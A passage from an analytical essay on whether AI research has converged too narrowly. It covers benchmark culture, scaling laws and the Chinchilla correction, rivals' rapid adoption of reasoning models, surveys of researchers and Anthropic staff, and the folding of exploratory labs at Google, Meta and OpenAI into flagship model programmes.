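The ceilings are also uncertain. Lu and colleagues fitted each cycle with a curve that has six parameters, but the cycle from 2012 to 2017 has only about six yearly counts. A curve that flexible could fit almost any smooth rise and fall. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that too few years have passed since 2022 to draw a definite conclusion about large language models.

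Even a perfect count would not show that losing variety makes the next breakthrough less likely. They themselves count three major AI breakthroughs in 14 years, so any narrowing has not yet prevented new ones. I find the evidence for a rush of attention after each breakthrough fairly convincing, and the evidence for exhaustion weak.

### Why benchmarks may favour one method

Counts of papers do not explain why researchers would converge. Koch and Peterson's explanation centres on benchmarks, which usually score methods by their accuracy. They base it on 45 interviews, archives and 90,000 papers from 14 leading conferences between 1993 and 2018.

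In the 1990s and 2000s, accuracy was the most important goal but not the only one. Papers often included learning curves, which plot accuracy against the number of training examples. A method that learned from little data could impress readers even if another method was slightly more accurate with more data. Theorists also valued simple models and mathematical guarantees.

Deep learning did poorly by some of those standards, but benchmarks favoured it because, after 2012, it was better than any rival at turning extra data and computing power into higher scores. Publication increasingly depended on achieving the best score, so the safest project was a small improvement to the leading network. As networks grew, they became harder to explain, and the field relied more on benchmarks because researchers had few other ways to judge them. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* makes the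 same argument and calls the relationship between deep learning and benchmarks a "symbiosis".

Larger networks also shifted influence to companies with enough data and computers to train them. A scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that adding data and computation was the path of least resistance because it guaranteed some improvement, while intellectual breakthroughs were unpredictable. In this account, researchers become alike because the same choice advances everyone's career, even if they don't copy one another or hide their doubts.

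Benchmarks alone cannot explain the narrowing, since several methods competed on them for about 25 years. They seem to produce a monoculture only when one method starts winning on nearly all of them, and those wins are also evidence that the method is better. Whether researchers are right to converge on it then depends on how well the scores reflect what people want from AI.

The evidence that deep learning crowded out its rivals is also less direct than the word "monoculture" suggests. Research output on rival methods stayed flat after AlexNet, and Koch and Peterson treat this as a decline in relevance because deep learning grew so much. But in Kitcher's model, an alternative's chance of success depends on how many people work on it, not on their share of the field. If 500 people keep working on a method while its rival grows from 500 to 50,000, the method's share of researchers falls from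 half to about 1%, but its chance of success in the model stays the same.

Koch and Peterson concede that this narrow system brought rapid progress. They argue that AI advanced most dramatically after, and largely because, researchers let outsiders set their goals. Researchers can evaluate work immediately with a benchmark score, while peer review and theoretical debate can take years. Koch and Peterson think it is impossible to answer whether monocultures are better or worse than basic science at producing knowledge.

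Lotfi and colleagues also accept the success, but argue that benchmarks benefited from ideas that had survived without them. Researchers kept working on neural networks, for example, through years when support vector machines scored better. A new method must compete with rivals that have had years of tuning, and may look poor until it has had the same. Lotfi and colleagues worry most about questions such as whether a system is safe or aligned, where people disagree about what success means and an early benchmark could entrench the wrong answer.

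They admit that nobody can observe the ideas a field has lost. One of their own examples shows that benchmarks do not keep out everything new. A 2014 paper introduced generative adversarial networks, in which two networks train against each other. The paper did not claim better results than existing methods, and a reviewer doubted that it was strong enough, but the conference accepted it, and it became one of the most cited papers in machine learning.

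Benchmarks may also be doing less to unify the field than they once did. Koch and Peterson's history ends in 2021, and *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) argues that the benchmarks developers now highlight serve marketing more than standardised measurement. Developers who choose their own tests no longer share a single target, although the tests they highlight still focus heavily on mathematics and science.

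### The missing evidence on concentration

A few institutions have great influence over what researchers measure. In an interview for AIhub's *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022), Koch described an earlier study of dataset use across about 130 research communities, which had relied increasingly on a few datasets since 2015. About 12 of roughly 400 institutions had created the datasets that accounted for at least half of all use. This concentration is among dataset makers rather than employers, and one university's dataset can shape the work of thousands of people who have never worked in the same place.

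None of these studies tests whether gathering researchers into fewer labs makes their work more alike. Klinger and colleagues compared company papers with others, which doesn't measure concentration, because two giant companies could produce as many papers as 50 small ones. Lu and colleagues tracked authors' moves between subjects but not between employers. Several people at large companies told Koch and Peterson that the big firms had locked the field into scaling, but their testimony doesn't show how much of this was due to there being few firms and how much to commercial pressure, which could affect any number of firms.

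As an indirect comparison, Lu and colleagues applied their noun count to structural biology and found a similar rise and fall in new terms around cryo-electron microscopy, a method of imaging frozen molecules that reached near-atomic detail in the 2010s. The method came from academic work on instruments, not from one company's research programme. New terms can therefore surge and fade after a breakthrough even when the leading researchers aren't concentrated in a few companies, though such concentration could still make the decline steeper in AI.

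Klinger and colleagues suggested tracking people who move from universities to companies. Comparing them with similar people who stayed at universities would come closer to a direct test. But someone who stops publishing on a topic after joining a lab may have abandoned it or may still be working on it in secret.

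## The convergence on scaling large language models

Since 2020, nearly every frontier lab has come to rely on scaling large language models. Supporters of scaling made numerical predictions and critics predicted failure, and many predictions from both sides have now been tested. The results are evidence about whether the labs were right to rely on scaling, which publication counts cannot establish.

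### What a scaling law predicts

A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The tester does the same for every token in a text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results. A token given a 50% chance contributes 0.69, and one given a 10% chance contributes 2.30.

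In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and nine colleagues at OpenAI found that loss fell along a smooth curve as training used more computing power. If *C* is the computing power and *C*₀ is a constant fitted to the data, the curve is

*L* = (*C*₀ / *C*)^0.05

Ten times the computing power multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, an 11% reduction. A hundred times the computing power reduces the loss by 21%, and halving it takes about a million times as much (2^20). Later versions of the formula add a constant for the part of language that no model could predict.

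These returns are poor but predictable, so a lab could train a few small models, extend the curve and estimate how a very expensive model would perform before paying for it. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss accurately from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. The 2020 paper also compared the Transformer with an older recurrent design, which fell behind on long passages. The labs therefore had some evidence against one alternative to the Transformer, but not against the many others that nobody had tested in this way.

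Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, had argued more broadly in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that because computing keeps getting cheaper, the programs that perform best in the long run are those that can use more of it, through search or learning. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He granted that over a few years, with a fixed computer, a researcher does best by building human knowledge into a program.

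He chose the examples with hindsight, and some of the winning methods had human knowledge built in. The networks that succeeded in vision, for instance, rely on the fact that the same pattern can appear anywhere in a picture. The essay also recommends any general method that benefits from computation, not language models in particular.

### A shared mistake about size

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. It could attempt new tasks after seeing a few examples in its instructions, and other labs soon built models as large or larger. Many of these labs also followed advice from the 2020 paper "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" that turned out to be wrong. According to the paper, a lab with ten times the computing power should make its model about 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much data. GPT-3, AI21's Jurassic-1,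 DeepMind's Gopher and the Megatron-Turing model from Microsoft and Nvidia were all trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter.

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind checked the advice by training more than 400 models. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), they concluded that model size and training data should grow at the same rate. They then trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 20 tokens per parameter. It outperformed Gopher, which was four times larger and had taken about the same computing power to train.

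For two years, several labs built badly proportioned models based on one group's estimate. Repeating the original study was expensive, so it was reasonable for each lab to rely on it, but their agreement added almost no evidence that the estimate was right. A competitor that could afford to repeat the work found the mistake. If one company had employed all the researchers, the mistake might have been found later. The corrected rule also strengthened the general case for scaling, because it produced better models for the same money.

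### How fast rivals adopted reasoning models

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI had trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics problems, where a program can check the result. In a simplified version of the Chinese company DeepSeek's method, the model makes eight attempts at a problem, and each attempt scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If two are right, the average score is 0.25. The right attempts are then 0.75 above the average and the wrong ones 0.25 below it, so training makes the model more likely to produce the right attempts and less likely to produce the wrong ones.

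Competitors had reasoning models of their own within months:

| Company | Country | Model | Days after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | China | R1-Lite-Preview | 69 |
| Alibaba | China | QwQ-32B-Preview | 77 |
| Google | United States | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 98 |
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi k1.5 | 130 |
| xAI | United States | Grok 3 | 158 |
| Anthropic | United States | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 165 |

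OpenAI kept its recipe secret, so these companies had to make the method work themselves. Their choices look like herding, but they learned more than followers in a simple cascade, who learn only what others chose. DeepSeek published its recipe in January 2025. One of its models, trained only by this kind of reinforcement learning, improved from 15.6% to 71.0% on a hard American school mathematics contest. DeepSeek had described its main algorithm in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview, so at least one rival was already working in the same direction.

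DeepSeek also tried two alternatives, scoring each step of the reasoning and searching through a tree of possible continuations, but reported in its paper that it could not get either to work well enough. That is useful evidence, but other labs may drop an idea because one careful team failed with it, as happened after Palmer's search for stomach bacteria.

Labs that adopted the same method at about the same time did not all see the same results at the same time. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that the acceleration was mainly at OpenAI. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar amount only in late 2025, perhaps because Anthropic got large-scale reinforcement learning to work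 later.

### The evidence that scaling works

In March 2025 the evaluation group METR estimated that the best models had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person about an hour. It expected this time horizon to double every seven months. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* shows four later models from OpenAI and xAI reaching the predicted lengths one to three months early. At the predicted rate, the horizon would have been about seven hours by November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The tasks differ, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the forecast was clearly too low.

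Mathematics provides another kind of evidence. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about how sharply waves can focus that had been open since 1991, and a proof-checking program confirmed the result. A model can do well on an exam because similar questions were in its training data, but it could not have memorised a proof of this conjecture because nobody had one.

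*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports the loss of 13 OpenAI models on company code that they had not seen in training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the first model to produce groundbreaking mathematics about 0.76. These losses correspond to giving the correct next token a typical probability of 37%, 40% and 47%.

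In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra and Denain calculated for METR that pretraining loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the ratio could be from four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend.

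A scaling law does not predict such a jump. If computing power grows by the same factor every year, the law implies that loss falls by the same percentage every year, so each fall is a little smaller than the last. The jump must have come from something else, whether better methods, better data or a sudden increase in computing power. In *gw's Shortform*, the commenter gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once.

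There are also doubts about the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions the researcher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artefact, but doubts that it is. OpenAI admits that the test text was small. Techkoll reports that the capability indexes kept by Epoch and METR show no matching jump. The figures are good evidence that pretraining still yields gains, but weaker evidence that overall progress sped up sevenfold.

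They also show that the labs differed more than it appeared. OpenAI's loss hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. In reply, Kaplan (2026) published a curve for Anthropic's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to Techkoll's account of that curve, Anthropic's loss kept falling through the same period. Kaplan led the 2020 study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer. The two companies sold similar products but had been improving them with different mixes of methods, and outsiders learned this only when both released their measurements. The curves can't be compared point by point because the test texts differ.

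### What "scaling" now includes

In 2020, "scaling" meant larger pretraining runs. By 2026, people used the word for almost any way of improving language models with more computation. GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) lists their scores on Epoch's index as 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which the 2020 formula does not cover.

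Open-weight models allow a rough estimate of how much progress happens outside pretraining. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared reasoning models whose base models had the same loss. Performance rose across successive models about 52% as fast as it did among the best open models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. Ivanov warns that the result may not apply to closed labs. Epoch AI also finds that better algorithms or data reduce the training computation needed for a given level of ability several-fold each year, although such estimates could be off by nearly a factor of ten.

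People at the labs had new ideas, and the labs funded them, but most were ways to get more from a language model. Pachocki describes the variety of modern methods as mostly ways to harness the intelligence that comes from one simpler process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. He regards this as a discovery, while critics who describe the field in similar terms regard it as a limitation.

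The broad meaning of "scaling" makes it hard to refute the claim that scaling works. If a bigger model disappoints but a new training stage improves it, supporters can count the improvement as a success for scaling, while critics can count it as proof that scaling was not enough.

### The critics and their forecasts

LeCun has made the boldest predictions of failure. In the January 2026 interview where he described a herd effect, he also argued that mistakes pile up as tasks get longer (DT Next compares them to cars in a motorway collision). If a model has probability *e* of making a fatal mistake at each step, it completes *n* steps correctly with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. With a 1% error rate, its chance of completing 500 steps correctly is 0.7%.

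The conclusion depends on the model never correcting a mistake. If it corrects 99 of every 100, the effective error rate is 0.01% and the chance of finishing rises to 95%. The forecast is now out of date. Reasoning models do correct themselves, and a 27-hour time horizon would be impossible if errors accumulated as the simple formula implies.

Other criticisms of the dominant approach have also held up poorly. At a Paris conference in February 2025, the computer scientist Michael Jordan called the race to build the biggest language model "not feasible", according to HEC Paris' *Are We All Wrong About AI?*, but the race continued and the models improved. LeCun told the same audience that the field should abandon reinforcement learning. Within two years, reinforcement learning had helped produce new mathematics.

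Yann LeCun's claim that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence is still open, partly because the labs no longer train on text alone. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that in April 2026 he called current systems "completely helpless" in the physical world. That complaint is also still open, since a system's ability to prove theorems does not show that it can handle the physical world.

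Speaking to Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024, François Chollet, who created the ARC test of abstract puzzles, estimated that OpenAI had set back progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as broadly capable as a person, by five to ten years (Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*). He argued that OpenAI had led the labs to stop publishing their best research and that language models had drawn attention away from everything else.

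At the time, language models did badly on Chollet's puzzles, with GPT-4o solving about 5%. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with far more computation. Chollet accepted that this was a real advance but attributed it to a new way of searching for solutions, not to a larger model. Both sides could cite the result as support for their view. His estimate of five to ten lost years cannot be checked, because it compares how the field developed with how it might have developed otherwise.

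Sutton came to doubt that language models were an example of his own lesson. He told Patel in September 2025 that these models learn to imitate what people write, and that people will run out of text to train them on. He expects systems that learn from the results of their own actions to overtake language models, just as learning programs overtook hand-built ones. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks partly does this, since the model learns from its own attempts. But the model still starts from human text, and its training stops before it reaches users.

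Two months later, Sutskever complained that scaling had appealed to companies because it was a low-risk way to spend money, whereas research might yield nothing. He placed the age of scaling between 2020 and 2025 and said that the field was returning to an age of research, though with big computers. He doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform the models.

OpenAI's loss began to fall steeply three months after he spoke, which seems to count against him. But if gw is right that much of the fall came from two years of accumulated research, it supports him. Settling this would require OpenAI to publish how much computing power each model used, which Raschka has also asked for.

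### What researchers outside the labs believed

In the best-known survey on the question, 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main scientific society for AI, conducted the survey for its 2025 panel on the future of AI research. About two thirds of the 475 respondents were academics.

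Respondents were asked only whether scaling current AI approaches would produce AGI, so the result does not show that three quarters of researchers reject the labs' strategy, though people often cite it that way. Somebody could think scaling will fall short of AGI and still consider it the best available research programme, or a very profitable one. The phrase "current AI approaches" is also unclear. Some respondents may have thought only of larger pretrained models, while others may have included the new reasoning models, most of which were a few weeks or months old when the panel published its report in March 2025. The respondents were also self-selected.

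The survey shows that agreement inside the labs did not extend to the field as a whole. If the academics were right, the labs had a shared bias. But the academics may have been slow to update because most of them could not train or even closely examine the largest models. Asking the same people the same question again after the results of 2026 would help separate these explanations.

### The gap between Anthropic's staff and the public

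A survey from inside one lab raises a similar problem. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of the Anthropic staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. Anthropic polled 1,334 employees and 10,980 adults in August 2026, according to the Korean summary *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026).

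Selection alone, without groupthink, could explain why nine in ten staff gave the same answer. The odds of a yes were about 10 to 1 among staff and 0.64 to 1 among the public. If people who expect such discoveries were 16 times as likely as others to end up working at Anthropic, 91% of its staff would expect them even if nobody had changed their mind. This is plausible, since a person who expects little from AI has little reason to apply. If 70% of qualified engineers already held the view, they would need to be only about four times as likely as the rest to join.

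Staff also have inside knowledge. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August AI agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Among people who used AI at work, 59% of staff and 26% of American adults said it cut the time a task took to a quarter or less. Yet the two groups held similar views about what AI could already do, so the staff were not simply better informed about the present. They may have inferred more from the pace of change they had seen, or from models the company had not released.

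Events since August support the staff's forecast. The proof of the local smoothing conjecture in October 2026 is arguably a Nobel-level discovery, although there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics. But a correct forecast does not rule out groupthink, because a close group can be right by luck. Employees also benefit financially if investors share their optimism.

Anthropic could learn more by surveying new hires before their first day and again a year later. The first survey would show the effect of selection. If opinions then became more favorable only among people with access to unreleased models, inside knowledge would be the likely cause. If they changed equally among the legal and catering teams, social influence would be more plausible. The surveys would not reveal whether staff hide their doubts unless they protected respondents' identities and respondents trusted that protection.

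### Is the consensus warranted?

Miller's conditions for trusting a consensus were independent lines of evidence, social diversity and shared standards. The evidence for scaling now includes loss on unseen text, performance on tasks timed against skilled people, computer-checked proofs and customers who keep paying. Each kind of evidence could mislead, but they are unlikely to all mislead in the same way.

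The researchers are less independent of one another than the measurements are. Four of the ten people who wrote the 2020 paper, including Kaplan, helped found Anthropic, so Anthropic's later belief in scaling does not independently confirm OpenAI's. DeepSeek and Moonshot provide better evidence because, although they took the idea from published work, their expectations could not make their training runs succeed. The first condition is comfortably met for the narrow claim that scaling language models makes them more capable.

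The evidence on social diversity is more mixed. American and Chinese companies and critics such as Kambhampati agree that language models are useful. But the people confident that the current approach leads to human-level intelligence mostly work for companies that sell language models. The academics in the AAAI survey had less to gain, though some compete with the labs for students and prestige.

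The labs' shared standards are the weakest point. Labs train their models on tasks with checkable answers and then report progress on such tasks. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), which announces a new research organisation, describes a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on these tasks and on open-ended ones. No program can mark the answer to an open-ended task, such as running a department or choosing a good research question.

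Epoch AI found something similar on a smaller scale. Three of its four measures of progress accelerated when reasoning models arrived. The fourth, which did not, tested models on unusual programming problems with only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that recent training had not emphasised. METR, however, reports improvement on hard-to-score tasks too. The gap between checkable and hard-to-score work could still widen if models improve faster at the checkable kind. People could then disagree about whether scaling is succeeding, even when looking at the same model, depending on whether they judge it by mathematics or management.

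Solomon's test is whether effort is in proportion to success. Language models have had most of the recent successes, and alternatives also receive money. The leading alternative is the world model, a system that learns to predict what will happen in an environment after an action. Quartz reports that Google DeepMind, Nvidia, xAI and new companies, including LeCun's, are working on world models, but calls them a "side bet" next to the tens of billions of dollars going into language models. LeCun's company has raised over $1 billion, far more than Rosenblatt or Grossberg ever had for neural networks, and that may be enough to give one alternative a fair trial.

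Most neglected ideas have had no such trial, and no one can tell from the success of language models what those ideas would have achieved. Suppose that method A has a loss of 3.0 on a small budget and follows the 2020 exponent of 0.05, while method B starts at 3.6 but has an exponent of 0.07. B's loss is 20% higher at first, and B overtakes A only after the budget has grown about 9,000 times. A lab that compared them only on the small budget would drop B. If it tested both again with a hundred times the budget, it would find that the gap had shrunk to 9% and have good reason to continue.

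Scaling laws could therefore help show that a neglected method deserves more work, if labs measured how quickly it improves with scale as well as how well it performs now. A few such tests would cost little compared with a flagship model, but they work only for methods that predict text. A robot that learns by handling objects has no loss on OpenAI's code, so comparing it with a language model would require a task that both can attempt.

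The labs have good reason to agree that scaling improves language models, and by late 2026 the opposite view would be hard to defend. They have weaker grounds for putting nearly all their effort into scaling, because it has a good record but has rarely been compared with other approaches at a similar scale. Their earlier mistake about model size also shows that they sometimes copy a number without checking it. Concentration in a few firms probably sped up the copying between OpenAI and Anthropic, but it cannot explain why companies in China, with different staff and investors, made the same choice.

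## The merging of exploratory research groups into flagship model programmes

Google, Meta and OpenAI all once gave prominent scientists room to pursue ideas that had little to do with their main products. Between 2023 and 2026, each company moved people, computing power or authority towards its flagship model programme, which builds its main general-purpose model. Few other groups had both the freedom and the computing power to test an alternative to large language models properly, so the changes at these three companies are useful evidence on whether having a few large employers narrows research.

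### Exploration and exploitation

March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, distinguishes between using an organisation's resources for exploration, the search for new possibilities through experiment, risk-taking and play, and for exploitation, the refinement and use of what already works. An organisation that only explores collects half-developed ideas without becoming very good at any of them, while one that only exploits may become excellent at an inferior method. Training a better version of an existing language model is mostly exploitation in this sense, even when it takes brilliant research.

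March thought that organisations drift towards exploitation without anyone choosing it. The rewards of exploitation come sooner and are more certain, whereas the benefits of exploration often go to another department or company. Each success also makes people more skilled at the familiar method, so a new method has to compete with years of practice.

He illustrated a related problem by simulating an organisation with 50 members. The organisation's official beliefs about 30 yes-or-no facts make up what he called the code. Members start with random beliefs about these facts, and the code starts with none. In each round, members adopt the code's beliefs at some rate, and the code moves towards the majority view of the members whose beliefs are more accurate than its own. Eventually everyone holds the same beliefs, but some of them can be false.

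The simulated organisation learned most when the code learned quickly from the members and the members learned slowly from the code. If members have a 90% chance in each round of replacing a dissenting belief with the official one, 1% of dissenting beliefs survive two rounds. If the chance is 10%, 81% survive. The code can improve only by learning from people who disagree with it, so members who conform quickly help themselves at first but leave the organisation with less to learn from.

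In March's model, replacing some members at random could help an organisation whose members conformed quickly, even though the recruits knew less on average than the people who left. The recruits helped because their beliefs differed, and March warned that the gain would shrink if the organisation chose people who already agreed with its code of shared beliefs. When the facts kept changing and nobody left, the code's accuracy eventually fell to chance.

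March also argued that one coordinated project tends to do better on average than several independent ones, but is less likely to produce an exceptional result. Suppose a merged team's score would average 70 with a standard deviation of 5. Two separate teams would average 65 each with a standard deviation of 10, and the company could use whichever result was better. If the scores follow a normal distribution, these are the company's chances of beating its best rival:

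| Best rival's score | One merged team | Better of two separate teams |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | 84% | 75% |
| 70 | 50% | 52% |
| 80 | 2% | 13% |

Merging research groups is the better choice when solid work is enough to win, but not when only an outstanding result will do. The advantage of separate teams depends on their having different ideas, because two teams that made the same choices would do little better than one.

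### Google's two laboratories

Jeff Dean co-founded Google Brain in the United States in 2011, and Google bought DeepMind, Demis Hassabis's London company, in 2014. The two AI research groups worked separately until ChatGPT surprised Google. In 2023, as Cai of Reuters recounts, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, merged them into Google DeepMind, with Hassabis as its head and Dean as chief scientist. In October 2024 Google also moved the Gemini app team into the merged lab.

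The merger seems to have achieved its immediate aim. Dean, Oriol Vinyals and Noam Shazeer led the work on Gemini. Many people in the industry thought Gemini 3, released in November 2025, had closed the gap with OpenAI and Anthropic. It did well enough that OpenAI declared an internal emergency.

Google then fell behind again. Its next flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro, missed three release dates in 2026. Three DeepMind engineers interviewed for *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) blamed the delays on giving too little priority to writing code. One traced the mistake to summer 2025, when Google was concentrating on protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat.

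Google failed here by choosing the wrong thing to exploit, not by exploring too little, since the rivals that pulled ahead were also training language models. Its merged lab had one set of priorities, and coding was too low on it. With two independent labs, one might have avoided the mistake, though both could have made it. The setback was temporary, since Gemini 4, still unreleased that August, is now among the strongest public models.

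On August 5, 2026, Hassabis gave up daily management of Google DeepMind to become its chairman and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over the lab and Gemini's development, reporting to Pichai without the title of chief executive (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). In a memo quoted in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, Kavukcuoglu called the "ambitious Gemini roadmap" his main focus. Dean and Vinyals left the same day, along with Sanjay Ghemawat, who had built much of Google's computing infrastructure with Dean, and Quoc Le, a co-founder of Google Brain.

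Engineers told Nolan that the lab was losing some of its independence, and one called the change a small step in a continuing trend. A Google spokesperson replied that DeepMind would keep its own leadership and research autonomy. Outsiders cannot easily check either account. DeepMind reportedly embargoes strategically sensitive papers for six months, so a drop in exploratory publications could reflect secrecy, a change of direction or both.

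Some work outside Gemini continued. Hassabis kept a small staff to study the effects of AGI on society and planned to spend more time at Isomorphic Labs, the drug discovery company that grew out of DeepMind. But AlphaFold, the work for which he won a Nobel Prize, dates from before the merger, when DeepMind was a separate laboratory, and three of AlphaFold's leading researchers have since gone to Anthropic. It is too early to tell whether the merged lab can produce something comparable.

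### Meta and the decline of FAIR

Yann LeCun founded the laboratory now called Fundamental AI Research (FAIR) when he joined Meta, then Facebook, in 2013. FAIR published most of its work and pursued questions with no obvious product. It also produced the first of Meta's Llama large language models in early 2023. SiliconANGLE's *Yann LeCun's new startup AMI Labs raises $1.03B to train world models* (2026) credits LeCun with overseeing the series, though he doubted that such models could lead to human-level intelligence.

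Llama's success shifted influence away from FAIR, because Meta gave later versions to a group closer to its products. In June 2025 Meta put FAIR and its product teams into a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. That October it cut about 600 jobs in the division, including some at FAIR, but spared the newly hired team building its next flagship models. LeCun announced his departure in November.

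Olson sees LeCun's departure as a sign that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had stopped looking for the next major innovation and was chasing the latest trend. The order of the cuts fits that view, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that Meta had fallen behind in a product it considered essential and reduced spending on everything else. A company can choose to abandon exploration while understanding well what it is giving up.

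Meta did gain ground. By August 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked a Meta model above the strongest model Google had released, according to Nolan. Meta had also recruited aggressively from its rivals, so the ranking does not show how much the company gained by shrinking FAIR. Even so, Meta's case shows that a company can weaken an exploratory laboratory without hurting its flagship in the short run, as March would have expected. Any harm would appear later, if world models or another of FAIR's interests became important and Meta no longer had the people who understood them.

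### Who gets the computers at OpenAI

OpenAI's researchers competed for resources inside one organisation, because it had no separate laboratory to absorb. In a February 2026 Financial Times report, reprinted in the Irish Times as *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*, ten current and former employees said the company had moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT.

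Researchers at OpenAI had to ask senior managers for computing credits. People close to the company said those who did not work on language models often had their requests refused, or received too few credits to validate their ideas. The teams behind the video generator Sora and the image generator DALL-E felt neglected. One person said OpenAI had wound down other projects unrelated to language models over the previous year. A former senior employee recalled feeling like a "second-class citizen" beside the main projects.

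Giving a project too little computing power may do more harm than rejecting it outright, because an underpowered experiment can produce a poor result that managers later treat as evidence against the idea.

Jerry Tworek's departure is the clearest example of a dispute over resources. He had led OpenAI's work on reasoning models and wanted to study continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from new data without losing what it learned earlier. People close to Tworek said OpenAI's leaders rejected his requests for more staff and computing power, which led to a stand-off with Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist. Pachocki disagreed with Tworek's particular approach and considered the existing language model design more promising. Tworek left in January 2026 after almost seven years.

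Tworek had argued openly for his idea, and an expert who disagreed with him controlled the resources, so this doesn't look like groupthink. Pachocki also had good reason to expect more from language models. The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models began to fall much faster the month after Tworek left, and by October the models were proving famous conjectures. This doesn't show that Tworek was wrong about continual learning, because OpenAI never gave his approach a comparable trial.

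Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected the Financial Times's account. He said that long-term, foundational research still received most of the company's computing power and investment, and that researchers were exploring questions beyond any single product in hundreds of projects they had started themselves.

Chen and the employees may both be right. Chen was talking about the time horizon of the research, and gave the example of building an automated AI researcher, while the employees were talking about whether research used language models. A ten-year project to automate research with language models would be long-term, but the employees would still count it as part of the main line of work. It could involve plenty of exploration in March's sense, but would do little to sustain work on alternatives to language models.

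The ten sources are a small and probably unrepresentative part of OpenAI's staff, since unhappy people have more reason to talk to reporters. Chen had a reason to reassure recruits and investors. OpenAI could help settle the matter by publishing the yearly share of research computing since 2022 that went to projects not based on language models.

### The case for a single programme

Bringing researchers together has advantages. Two separate groups may each train a large model to answer the same question, and both may lack the computers to do it well. In the earlier example of ten researchers and two methods, only the large lab had reason to back both. Google DeepMind is big enough to do the same, but whether it does depends on its managers.

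Ideas can also move faster when researchers work beside the people who build the product. Chen argued that combining research with real-world use gives researchers quicker feedback. Reasoning models are the best example. The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled* traces o1 to a research effort that Tworek worked on, first called Q-Star and then Strawberry. This uncertain project became the basis of OpenAI's main products, and competitors adopted the method within months.

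A small independent group probably could not have done this first. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems works only if the model already solves some of them, so the researchers needed a strong language model to start from. A flagship programme is well suited to exploring ideas that build on its own model, but it offers much less to someone who wants to replace that model. Tworek's career at OpenAI illustrates both points.

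Tworek said on the podcast *Core Memory* that all the major labs were improving the same Transformer technology and that their products barely differed. He blamed competition, the cost of computing and organisational structures that separated teams. He also thought that very high pay made researchers unwilling to risk their jobs on an idea that might fail. OpenAI had reportedly dropped the waiting period before new employees received their shares, which might make people a little more willing to take risks.

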